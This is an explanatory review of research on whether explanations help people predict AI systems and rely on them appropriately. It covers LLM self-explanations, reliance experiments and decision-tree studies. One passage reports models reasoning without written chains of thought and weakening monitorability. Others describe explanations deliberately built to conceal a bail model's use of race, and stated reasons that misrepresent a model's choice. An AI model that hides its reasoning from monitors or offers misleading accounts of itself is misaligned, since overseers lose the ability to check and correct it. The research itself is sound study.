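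The researchers first asked 24 students to think aloud while predicting wine quality or whether mushrooms were edible, with the outputs renamed "Type 1" and "Type 2". The students used seven strategies. For forward simulation, those shown weights either did approximate arithmetic or relied on a rough sense of which output each feature favored. Those shown rules followed the tree from question to question.

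For counterfactual simulation, participants had to change one feature just enough to flip the output. Those shown weights worked backwards through the arithmetic, either exactly or by rough estimate, while those shown rules moved a feature across one of the tree's thresholds. With either format, some people repeated a change they had made earlier.

In the main study, 340 online participants each did 40 forward and 40 counterfactual trials. The explanations used weights, rules or a mixture of the two, and participants sometimes had the explanation in view and sometimes worked from memory. The main comparisons for forward simulation were as follows.

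| Data and condition | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, explanation in view | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Wine, from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |

Rules suited the mushroom data, where the features' effects do not simply add up, and weights suited the wine data. Rules were also much harder to remember. Without the tree in view, people's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. People given weights showed no significant drop.

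Counterfactual simulation was harder throughout. On wine, people flipped the output in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules, but on mushrooms the formats did not differ significantly. In an earlier experiment cited in *Features of Explainability* (2022), people using rules also did worse on counterfactual questions, though they predicted outputs quickly and accurately.

To explain these results, the researchers built CoXAM, a computer simulation of a person using the explanations. It stores each weight, threshold and branch as a separate memory, which fades with time and strengthens with use. Recalling a tree takes a chain of such memories, and one failure can break the chain. A vague sense that alcohol counts in a wine's favour is much more robust. CoXAM chooses among the strategies by weighing accuracy against effort:

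V(s) = U(s) − γ · E[T(s)]

Here U(s) is the probability that strategy s gives the right answer, E[T(s)] is its expected time, and γ is how much the person minds spending time. A person with a high γ will accept a less accurate strategy if it is quick. CoXAM attributed about 43% of the counterfactual trials with rules to repeating an earlier change, which was the fastest and least accurate strategy.

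After the researchers fitted CoXAM to each participant's answers, its forward accuracy correlated with the participants' at 0.91 across 12 conditions. The correlation was lower for counterfactual trials, at 0.72. The account is therefore consistent with what people did, but the researchers inferred the strategies in the main study from answers and did not observe them directly.

The experiment compared the two explanation formats but had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much either format helped. The researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so the results may be too optimistic for the general public.

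### Point and interval counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation can name a single change or a range of changes. In the house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues, a point counterfactual gave one set of feature values at which the AI's estimate would have been €50,000 lower. An interval counterfactual gave a lower and upper limit for each feature. Other participants got SHAP scores or no explanation.

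In the first 20 trials, participants saw a house's features, the AI's estimate and the explanation, and then estimated the true price. Only the interval group made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations. Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals improve understanding of the model and are better than the other types. However, the point group narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079), and the three types of explanation did not differ significantly.

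This part of the experiment also measured how well people estimated prices when they could see the AI's answer, which tests the task boundary. The next 20 trials showed participants only the house, so they were closer to forward simulation. In those trials, no explanation significantly improved guesses of the AI's estimate, and none improved guesses of the true price.

In the last 30 trials, participants chose whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it. The interval group chose the AI more often than the group without explanations, as long as all the house's features were visible. People generally made larger errors on their own than when they followed the AI. The interval group's advantage in the first trials may therefore have come from staying closer to the AI's estimate rather than from better understanding how the AI produced it.

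### Feeling able to predict a system

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a questionnaire to measure how predictable a system seems to its users. People rate six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", from 1 to 7. The researchers compared these ratings with actual predictions from 200 people.

The system classified restaurant reviews as positive or not by adding up a score for each word. Participants studied 20 examples, half of which it had misclassified, and then predicted its output for new sentences. Some had seen heat maps or bar charts of the word scores. Others saw no explanations and used a version that added random noise to the scores, which made its behaviour less consistent.

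Although heat maps and bar charts contained the same information, people who had seen heat maps found the system more predictable than those who had seen bar charts, but their predictions were no more accurate. Noise made predictions significantly worse without making the system seem less predictable. The simple correlation between how predictable people rated the system and how accurately they predicted it was 0.05, practically zero. In a statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and accounted for trust and other factors, people who found the system more predictable did predict it somewhat better, while those who trusted it more predicted it worse.

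In an earlier study with another 200 people, the ratings had followed actual predictability well. That study used an invented system that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B, so participants could rely only on the examples. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the restaurant reviews misled people, who could judge for themselves whether a review was positive and mistook this for knowing what the system would do.

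## Whether language models' explanations of themselves help people predict them

A language model can explain its own answers in words. If a bank used one to screen loans, an officer could ask why it refused the applicant earning 55,000 and get a fluent paragraph about income and risk. The explanation requires no separate method such as SHAP, and the officer can read it without training. Researchers test whether such explanations help people with counterfactual simulation, which here means predicting the model's answer to a changed question.

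### How a model explains itself

A language model writes text one small piece at a time and computes each piece from everything written so far. If the prompt tells the model to reason step by step and then answer, the written reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, can therefore influence the answer. A justification written after the answer cannot have contributed to it.

A chain of thought can influence a model's answer without fully explaining it. The model might have given the same answer whatever reasoning it wrote, or relied on something it left out.

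Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give further reasons to doubt models' explanations of themselves. A model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, and they argue that it has no access to information about how it produced the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Models tend to agree with their users and sometimes make things up, so an explanation can be coherent and still be wrong about what caused the answer.

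A self-explanation could still be useful for prediction. If the model writes that it refused the applicant for earning less than 60,000, and it does approve similar applicants who earn more, the officer can rely on the explanation regardless of how the model produced it.

### Machine and human judges

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used yes/no questions that require unstated background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They collected answers, chains of thought and justifications from three language models, then changed each question in seven ways to produce seven sets of follow-up questions. Language models wrote three of the sets. The other four reversed an assumption, replaced a word, changed a quantifier such as "all", or added a fact.

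In one item, the model answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. Its explanation mentioned that Oscars and pins have different shapes and weights, that Oscars are awards, and that the game would damage them. The follow-up question was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if someone modified them to the size, shape and weight of standard pins. The reason about shape and weight suggests that the model would now answer yes, but the other two suggest that it would still answer no.

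Two other language models, the judges, predicted the answers to the follow-ups. Chains of thought raised the weaker judge's accuracy by 30.2 percentage points on average and the stronger judge's by 14.9. Justifications raised accuracy by similar amounts, 31.5 and 15.6 points.

These gains are large partly because judges could decline to guess, and the scoring counted that as a wrong answer. The table shows the weaker judge's results for GPT-4's chains of thought, on follow-ups that GPT-4 also wrote.

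| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of follow-ups the judge guessed | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Accuracy when it guessed | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy over all follow-ups | 47.6% | 80.7% |

Overall accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge guessed, multiplied by the accuracy of those guesses. It rose by 33 points, although the guesses became only 4 points more accurate. If the judge had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, the gain would have been about 16 points. The explanations let the judge answer many more questions without its guesses becoming less accurate, but the 33-point rise exaggerates how much better it could predict the model.

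Explanations also made the judges less likely to assume that the model would repeat its first answer, especially when that answer was wrong. In those cases, when GPT-4 wrote the explanations and language models wrote the follow-up questions, the judges predicted the original answer 20 to 30 percentage points less often.

Hong and Roth also tested GPT-4's explanations on 28 student volunteers, who had to answer every question yes or no. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With about 100 questions of each type, the two-point gain in accuracy could easily be chance. Practice could also have contributed, because the volunteers saw the questions without explanations first.

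When the follow-up added a fact, people's accuracy rose from 76% without explanations to 82% with them. When it reversed an assumption, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

The volunteers' written comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned programmes that give free school lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used this to predict the model's answer about guaranteed lunches. But a persuasive detail could also mislead. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded from it that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this comment to illustrate how people abandoned correct predictions after reading an explanation.

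Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations help both people and machine judges predict a model's behavior. Their evidence for people is weak, and it is a concern that people's confidence jumped while their accuracy barely changed. The machine results are a poor substitute for human ones, since the machine judges and the volunteers made the same prediction only about 60% of the time.

### The case for faithfulness

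The strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They start from the idea that a faithful explanation should reveal the criteria a model uses, and so help an observer predict its answers to similar questions. Their measure is normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the accuracy of predictions made without the explanation, and A₁ is the accuracy with it. The NSG is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation achieves. It is 1 if the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 if it leaves accuracy unchanged, and negative if it lowers accuracy. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to about 82%. This gain of less than 10 points gives an NSG of 34.7% because accuracy could have risen by only 27.5 points.

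Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on questions from seven datasets about health, business and ethics. A typical question described a patient and asked whether the patient had heart disease. The researchers mostly varied the questions by using other real records that differed in at most two features, which avoided the medically impossible patients that invented changes could produce. Five language models acted as judges on 7,000 pairs of questions, and no people took part.

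All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The gains in plain accuracy were 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Very small models explained themselves poorly, but beyond a modest size, scale brought no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 is much more capable than Gemma 3 4B but had a lower NSG, 28.4%.

The gain also depended on the judge. The two strongest judges improved by about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three, because they already predicted well without explanations. Some of the gain came from judges less often predicting a change in the model's answer when it stayed the same. They made this mistake in 17% to 39% of such cases without explanations, and in 12% to 20% with them.

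Almost any sensible explanation might correct that habit, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. These replacements had average NSGs of 28.0% to 33.2%, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but about nine-tenths of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation.

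The remaining advantage can matter in individual cases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave their job. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude mentioned low pay, an entry-level position, age and education. The two models then disagreed about a similar employee with more education and more time at the company. All five judges correctly predicted a model's answer about the second employee when they saw its own explanation, and incorrectly when they saw the other model's.

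Mayne and colleagues interpret this advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. It also appeared in the Gemma models, which do no separate reasoning before they respond, so access to earlier reasoning text can't fully explain it. The advantage is evidence that self-explanations contain something specific to the model, but it doesn't prove that a model can inspect its own computation. A model that gives tenure a lot of weight when it makes a prediction may do the same when someone asks what matters. Its explanation would then be informative even if the model hadn't examined how it made the prediction.

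### When the explanations misled

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five judges predict wrongly after reading it. Among the models for which they list figures, this happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, most often with the smallest models. The definition doesn't require the judges to have been right without the explanation, so the explanations may not have caused all of these errors.

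In one of the clearest examples, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

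The moral dilemmas had the lowest average NSG of the seven datasets, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes predictions. For some models, the explanations made moral choices harder to predict. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4% on these questions.

The other datasets provide little evidence that this is because models conceal socially sensitive reasons. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changes in race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting complicated criteria into words.

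Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, a judge who always knew the model's most common answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, but the NSG with the model's explanations was 35.6%.

### Reasoning before the answer or a justification after it

Hong and Roth's first study found almost no difference between chains of thought and justifications, but their next, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), found a large one. They asked three small language models questions about Wikipedia passages, then had a judge predict their answers to other questions about the same passages. Chains of thought raised the judge's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, while justifications raised it by 3 to 4.

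They also tested feature attributions converted into sentences. Naming the sentence in the passage that most influenced the model raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, much more than the model's own justification did. When a language model rewrote the attributions more fluently, the gain fell to about 2 points.

Much of the benefit from chains of thought came from information about the passage. For example, one passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The judge had to predict how the model would answer a question about when the Eastern office was founded, and it first expected a date. After reading a chain of thought that included the fact that the passage never mentioned this office, the judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. That information would help predict any competent model. Chains of thought from the Llama model raised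 the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points when it was predicting Llama and by 18.2 points on average when it was predicting the other two models.

Mayne and colleagues found the opposite ranking. For the Qwen models, the short explanations shown to users helped prediction more than the reasoning traces, which were more than five times as long. The studies used different questions, models and judges, so they do not show that either kind of explanation is better in general.

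Reasoning traces may also become less informative. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve competition problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while earlier models could do so only for problems that take about 6 minutes. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue, because they found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that better-trained base models reason better without a written chain of thought. The more a model can reason this way, the less its stated reasons have to include whatever determined its answer.

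### Language models in place of people

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from language models predicting other language models. This is much cheaper than recruiting people, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* shows how it can go wrong. The paper studied explanations of text classifiers, which are models that sort texts into categories such as professions or emotions. A language model predicted the classifier's output for new texts.

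The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a judge that always gave the correct category would score 0.5. On several datasets, judges scored above 0.7 when they knew only the task and the names of the categories. They had seen no explanations and no examples of the classifier's behaviour. Even if they matched the classifier on every text it got right, they must also have matched at least 40% of its errors:

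0.7 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4

The judges were apparently solving the task themselves and making some of the same mistakes as the classifier. Including many of the classifier's errors in a test, as Hase and Bansal did, therefore doesn't fully prevent this shortcut when the judge is a language model. Explanations raised the judges' scores slightly in most of the tests. Telling the judge to simulate the classifier generally lowered its score.

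One remedy is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the judge has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. The researchers showed that this creates another shortcut. They tested an "explanation" that gave only the category's real name, for example by associating Class_0 with "surgeon". It didn't describe how the classifier worked, but it beat every real method they compared it with, all of which described the classifier's internal features in words.

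These results do not overturn the findings of Hong and Roth or Mayne and colleagues. Both groups subtracted the judges' accuracy without explanations, so a judge's own ability to answer the questions cannot by itself produce a gain. Neither group hid the meaning of the answers, so explanations could not leak a hidden label. The classifier study also used judges with at most 15 billion parameters (learned weights) and no reasoning, and stronger judges may make better use of explanations.

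However, an explanation can improve a judge's predictions by helping the judge solve the task, and subtracting a baseline does not remove this benefit. The results with borrowed explanations and Llama chains of thought suggest that the benefit is large. An improvement in a judge's predictions is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is faithful. It also does not show that people would improve as much, and the only human test in these studies found a gain of two points.

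### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Herrewijnen and colleagues respond to the doubts about faithfulness by proposing another standard, actionability, which is whether an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. They consider self-explanations very plausible and questionably faithful, but potentially very actionable. A language model could translate a technical explanation into plain words for someone without training. It could also give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Or several models could generate arguments for different positions.

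They argue, in part, that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit language models. Many tests remove or change words in the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. But a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and removing a comma can change its answer. It may also answer from what it learned in training rather than from the input. Some models still output a sentiment after researchers delete every word that expressed one.

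These objections have less force against the study by Mayne and colleagues. Most of their changed questions came from real records, and often more than one feature changed at once. They measured the effect of randomness for two models. They also tried three wordings of the prompt with Qwen3-32B on three datasets, and the NSG stayed between 26.3% and 29.9%. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite this study but leave simulatability out of their discussion because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. That omits the evidence most relevant to their own standard, since one use of an explanation is to predict what a model will do.

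They still value faithfulness, writing that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and describing actionability as a complement to faithfulness. But they also recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, whose value doesn't depend on revealing how the model reached its conclusion. These positions are hard to reconcile as general claims, but each is reasonable for certain uses.

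A doctor can check an argument for a diagnosis against the patient's symptoms and test results. If the argument holds up, it is useful even if it had nothing to do with the model's output. (Whether people check such arguments carefully enough is another matter, because language models can also write persuasive text for wrong answers.)

Herrewijnen and colleagues also want developers, regulators and affected people to use self-explanations to audit and contest automated decisions. What the model based its decision on matters a great deal for these uses. An auditor who accepted GPT-5.2's explanation of the car dilemma would conclude that it treated men and women alike, and only the swapped version of the question would show otherwise.

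## Helping people decide when to follow a system's advice

A loan officer can follow or override a model's recommendation, and the recommendation can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Officer follows | Officer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Correct decision | Underreliance |
| Model is wrong | Overreliance | Correct decision |

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. When there are only two possible answers, this is the same as deciding correctly. With more than two, a person can reject the model's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one.

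Complementary performance is a stricter standard. The person and the model together have to make more correct decisions than either would alone.

### A worked example

Suppose that officers decide 100 applications and the model is right about 80 of them. The table compares their decisions with and without explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 72 | 78 |
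| Right advice overridden (underreliance) | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong advice followed (overreliance) | 12 | 18 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 8 | 2 |
| Total agreement with the model | 84 | 96 |
| Total correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

With explanations, the officers accept six more right recommendations and six more wrong ones, so they still make 80 correct decisions. They now follow 18 of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of 12, so more of their errors come from following the model. Someone who measured only accuracy would miss this change and conclude that the explanations had no effect. If the model mostly errs by wrongly refusing people with incomes between 50,000 and 60,000, those applicants are worse off than before.

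In symbols, let a be the share of cases in which the model is right, r the share of right advice that people follow, and w the share of wrong advice that they follow. Then

accuracy = a · r + (1 − a) · (1 − w).

The share of correct decisions is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 without explanations and 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.80 with them. The difference r − w, between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, measures how well they tell the two apart. It is 1 if they do so perfectly and 0 if they follow both equally often. In the example, it falls from 0.30 without explanations to 0.075 with them.

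Officers do better than the model alone only if they override wrong advice more often than right advice. Here they override both equally often, 8 times each without explanations and 2 times each with them, so there is no complementary performance in either case.

People's accuracy can also rise without their getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. If they follow both kinds more often, so that r and w each increase by d, their accuracy changes by (2a − 1) · d, where a is the model's accuracy. With a model that is right 80% of the time, following both kinds of advice 10 percentage points more often raises people's accuracy by 6 percentage points.

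### Mistakes people would have made anyway

A person who follows wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people to judge whether tutors had praised pupils effectively. About half were trained tutors, and the rest were recruited through an online platform. The language model GPT-4 supplied labels, and the researchers chose the items so that 80% of the labels were right.

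The table shows how often people gave the wrong answer on items that the model had labelled wrongly.

| | Tutors | Online recruits |
|---|---|---|
| No label shown | 52% | 54% |
| Label only | 66% | 76% |
| Label and written explanation | 75% | 80% |

Much of the apparent overreliance in the lower rows would have happened without the model. Written explanations still significantly increased overreliance, but they also reduced underreliance and had no significant effect on accuracy, much as in the worked example. Tutors took about 10 seconds per item with a written explanation, compared with 6 with the label alone. Showing highlights in the text also slowed people down but did not significantly affect overreliance. These rates are fairly rough because each participant saw only four wrong labels per condition.

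To measure whether people rely on advice appropriately, researchers can ask for an answer before showing the advice. They can then count how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice (relative AI reliance), and how often people who start out right resist incorrect advice (relative self-reliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance. Twenty collected an answer before showing the advice, but only ten reported relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. Accuracy was the most common measure, although it doesn't show which kinds of advice people followed.

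### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Several early experiments found that people made better decisions when a model explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) lists eight such studies and notes that the model would have done better alone in all of them. In one, people alone detected fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy, the model alone with 87.0%, and people assisted by the model with 74.6%. When a model does better alone, almost anything that makes people follow it more often will improve their accuracy.

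Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test items on which the model was about as accurate as people. Their experiments involved 1,626 online workers, with about 100 in each condition. Two tasks were to decide whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive or negative. Each participant judged 50 reviews, and the model classified about 84% of them correctly. The third task had 20 four-option logic questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and the model answered 65% correctly. People earned a bonus for high accuracy, but on the review tasks they could not get it by copying the model.

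Some participants worked alone. Others saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, a percentage expressing how sure it was. The remaining groups also saw one of these explanations:

- reasons for the recommended answer
- reasons for the recommended answer and for the runner-up
- an adaptive version, which added reasons for the runner-up only when the model's confidence was low

For reviews, LIME chose the words to highlight as reasons. Another group saw adaptive explanations with phrases a researcher had picked by hand. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote short arguments because no automated method produced reasonable ones.

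People assisted by the model were more accurate than either the model or unassisted people on all three tasks. On beer reviews, unassisted people were right 82% of the time, the model 84%, and people who saw the model's recommendation and confidence 89%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, even when the explanations were hand-picked phrases. On beer reviews, people who also saw reasons for the recommended answer were right 88% of the time.

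The overall figures combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, giving reasons for the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they became more likely to accept its recommendation in both cases. But on book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the model's mistakes on book reviews obvious and learned to rely on it less.

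The adaptive explanations made people agree with the model less often when its confidence was low, but this was not enough to improve their accuracy. After rejecting the model's answer, people still had to find the right one themselves.

Explanations had difficulty improving on the confidence score because it already gave people a good idea of where to look for errors. The model got only one of the 25 beer reviews on which it was most confident wrong, but it got seven of the other 25 wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show that explanations are useless to people who would otherwise see only a recommendation.

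### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers. Its often-cited figure of 370 is the number of effect sizes, not studies. An effect size is one measured difference between two conditions, so an experiment with several conditions or measures can contribute many.

Each difference is given as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23), so the combination did not achieve complementary performance.

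Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison.

| | Effect sizes | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without explanations | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might put less emphasis on explanations. But this result is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because the two rows come from many different tasks, models and groups of people. It also averages over every kind of explanation, so it could hide some that help and others that harm. There were too few studies to test whether explanations work better with particular types of AI.

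Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI achieved alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface for two tasks, with a model that was right 73% of the time on each. People alone scored 55% on fake hotel reviews and 81% on bird photographs. With the model's help, they scored 69% on the reviews, worse than the model alone, and 90% on the birds, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. This fits the loan example, in which an officer needs to know who repays to spot a wrong refusal.

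The same researchers later built a system of AI agents that finds and analyses new studies of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and the overall pattern was similar. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second comparison uses only the 171 effect sizes from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

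This time, explanations were associated with significantly larger improvements over people working alone (p = 0.002). The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors tested, and studies that used explanations may have differed in other ways from those that did not. Even if explanations caused the larger improvements, they may simply have made people follow a good model more often.

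### Newer experiments on reliance

Language models can write explanations as persuasive prose. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether such explanations help or harm decisions. Each of the 320 participants judged either whether people earned more than a certain income or whether students would pass a course. GPT-4o provided a prediction for each case, either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each combination of task and explanation condition had 40 participants.

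The researchers expected persuasive texts to reduce accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. People followed the model more often when they saw explanations, but the increase over seeing the prediction alone was significant only for the neutral texts, and extreme persuasion seems to have put some people off.

In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance came from cases where the model was wrong. Fewer people outperformed the model when they got persuasive texts (18 of 80 with mild persuasion, 19 of 80 with extreme persuasion) than when they got neutral texts (25 of 80) or no explanation (24 of 80), but the difference was not statistically significant.

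Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that explanations improved decisions. They studied multi-modal advice, which combines different kinds of information, here photographs of a used car and its technical specifications. A language model judged whether the asking price was reasonable, and the researchers selected cars so that the model was right 75% of the time. The 240 participants, 60 per condition, each judged 16 cars. Some saw only the model's overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications.

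The table gives the outcomes as percentages of all decisions.

| Advice shown | Right, followed | Right, overridden | Wrong, followed | Wrong, overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 50.8 | 24.2 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 61.8 |
| Overall verdict, explained | 53.9 | 21.1 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| All three verdicts | 54.1 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 63.1 |
| All three verdicts, explained | 58.0 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 66.9 |

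Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw only the overall verdict and by 3.8 points for those who saw all three. The combined effect was significant in the planned one-sided test (p = 0.025).

But people did not get significantly better at telling right advice from wrong. r − w was about 12 points with or without explanations for those who saw only the overall verdict. It rose from about 9 to 13 points for those who saw all three, but explanations did not have significantly different effects on following right and wrong advice. The improvement is mostly what we would expect if people followed a fairly good model more often. Participants in every condition would have done better by always following the model, which was right 75% of the time.

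The separate verdicts had a similar effect, but only when they agreed with each other. Seeing them agree reduced how often people overrode wrong advice, from 37.5% of cases to 25.0%. But agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had kept the model's accuracy at 75% whether or not the verdicts agreed.

Explanations can also change what people look at. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 hospital staff wore eye-tracking glasses while they reviewed suggested changes to a shift plan. Twelve were ward managers or assistant managers, who regularly make such plans. Each person reviewed six suggestions with brief explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

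With explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the plan itself fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. On average, the staff accepted 4.50 of the six suggestions when given explanations and 4.44 without them, not a significant difference. Their confidence in their decisions also hardly changed.

Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that explanations reduced the need to check the plan. That would be a concern if the plan contained a problem that the explanation left out. But the explanations also gave people more to read beside the suggestions, which could account for some of the shift. The study didn't measure whether the suggestions were right, so we can't tell whether people relied on them appropriately. With 16 participants, it could also easily have missed a moderate change in acceptance.

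### An explanation designed to win trust

The explanations in these experiments were not meant to deceive anyone, but Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, investigated what happens when someone designs an explanation to hide a model's faults. They built a model that advised on bail by classifying defendants as risky or not, and deliberately let it use race and gender. For example, one rule classified African American men who did not pay rent as risky.

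They then produced a second set of rules that imitated the model's outputs without mentioning race or gender. To do this, they adapted a program that searches for short if-then rules matching a model. They barred it from using either feature and rewarded it for including features that experts would want to see, such as earlier failures to appear in court.

This is possible because other features can stand in for the hidden ones. Suppose that, in the available data, all defendants from one racial group rent their homes and all the others own theirs. A model that classifies the first group as risky would then give the same outputs as the rule "renters are risky". The usual measure of such an imitation is its fidelity, the probability that its output matches the model's:

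fidelity = P(e(X) = g(X))

Here g is the model and e is the explanation. The rule about renters has a fidelity of 1 on these data, but it is wrong about what the model uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead people in this way.

In one experiment, experts in law and criminal justice saw either a misleading explanation of a model or its real rules. Those who saw the misleading explanation were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model. This ratio depends partly on how few people trusted the model after seeing its real rules. The experiment measured trust, not whether the experts would have followed the model's advice on actual defendants. But if the misleading explanation imitated the model perfectly, the experts could not have discovered the deception just by comparing its predictions with the model's outputs, since the two would match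 for every defendant in the data.

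## Why an accurate account of a model may not reveal its mistakes

An accurate explanation can leave a model's mistakes hidden. The loan officer knew that the model's income cutoff was 60,000 but still couldn't tell that refusing the applicant who earned 55,000 was a mistake. Chen and colleagues proved that no explanation made from the model alone can reveal the model's mistakes unless the reader knows something about the task.

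### Explanations made from the model alone

They point out that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods all explain a decision by running or inspecting the trained model, and that none of them checks whether the applicant will repay. For a given model g and case X, the explanation is therefore the same whatever the correct answer is.

A bank might use the same model, with its cutoff of 60, in two towns. In the first, borrowers with incomes of 50 or more repay their loans, while in the second only those with incomes of 60 or more do. An applicant earning 55 would get the same refusal and the same explanation in both towns, but the refusal would be a mistake only in the first. An officer who knows nothing else about borrowers could not tell from the explanation which town they are in.

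Chen and colleagues proved two theorems:

- **Theorem 1:** When people cannot see the model's output, an explanation made from the model alone can help them predict it.
- **Theorem 2:** When people can see the output, such an explanation cannot improve their knowledge of the correct answer, or of whether the model is wrong, beyond what the output already tells them.

The first theorem holds because the explanation carries information about g. The second holds because, for a given case and model, the explanation is statistically independent of the correct answer. The second also assumes that the output is the best answer the model can give. Otherwise the explanation could expose useful information that the model had computed but not used. Both theorems describe what people could achieve if they reasoned perfectly, so they don't predict how real people will react.

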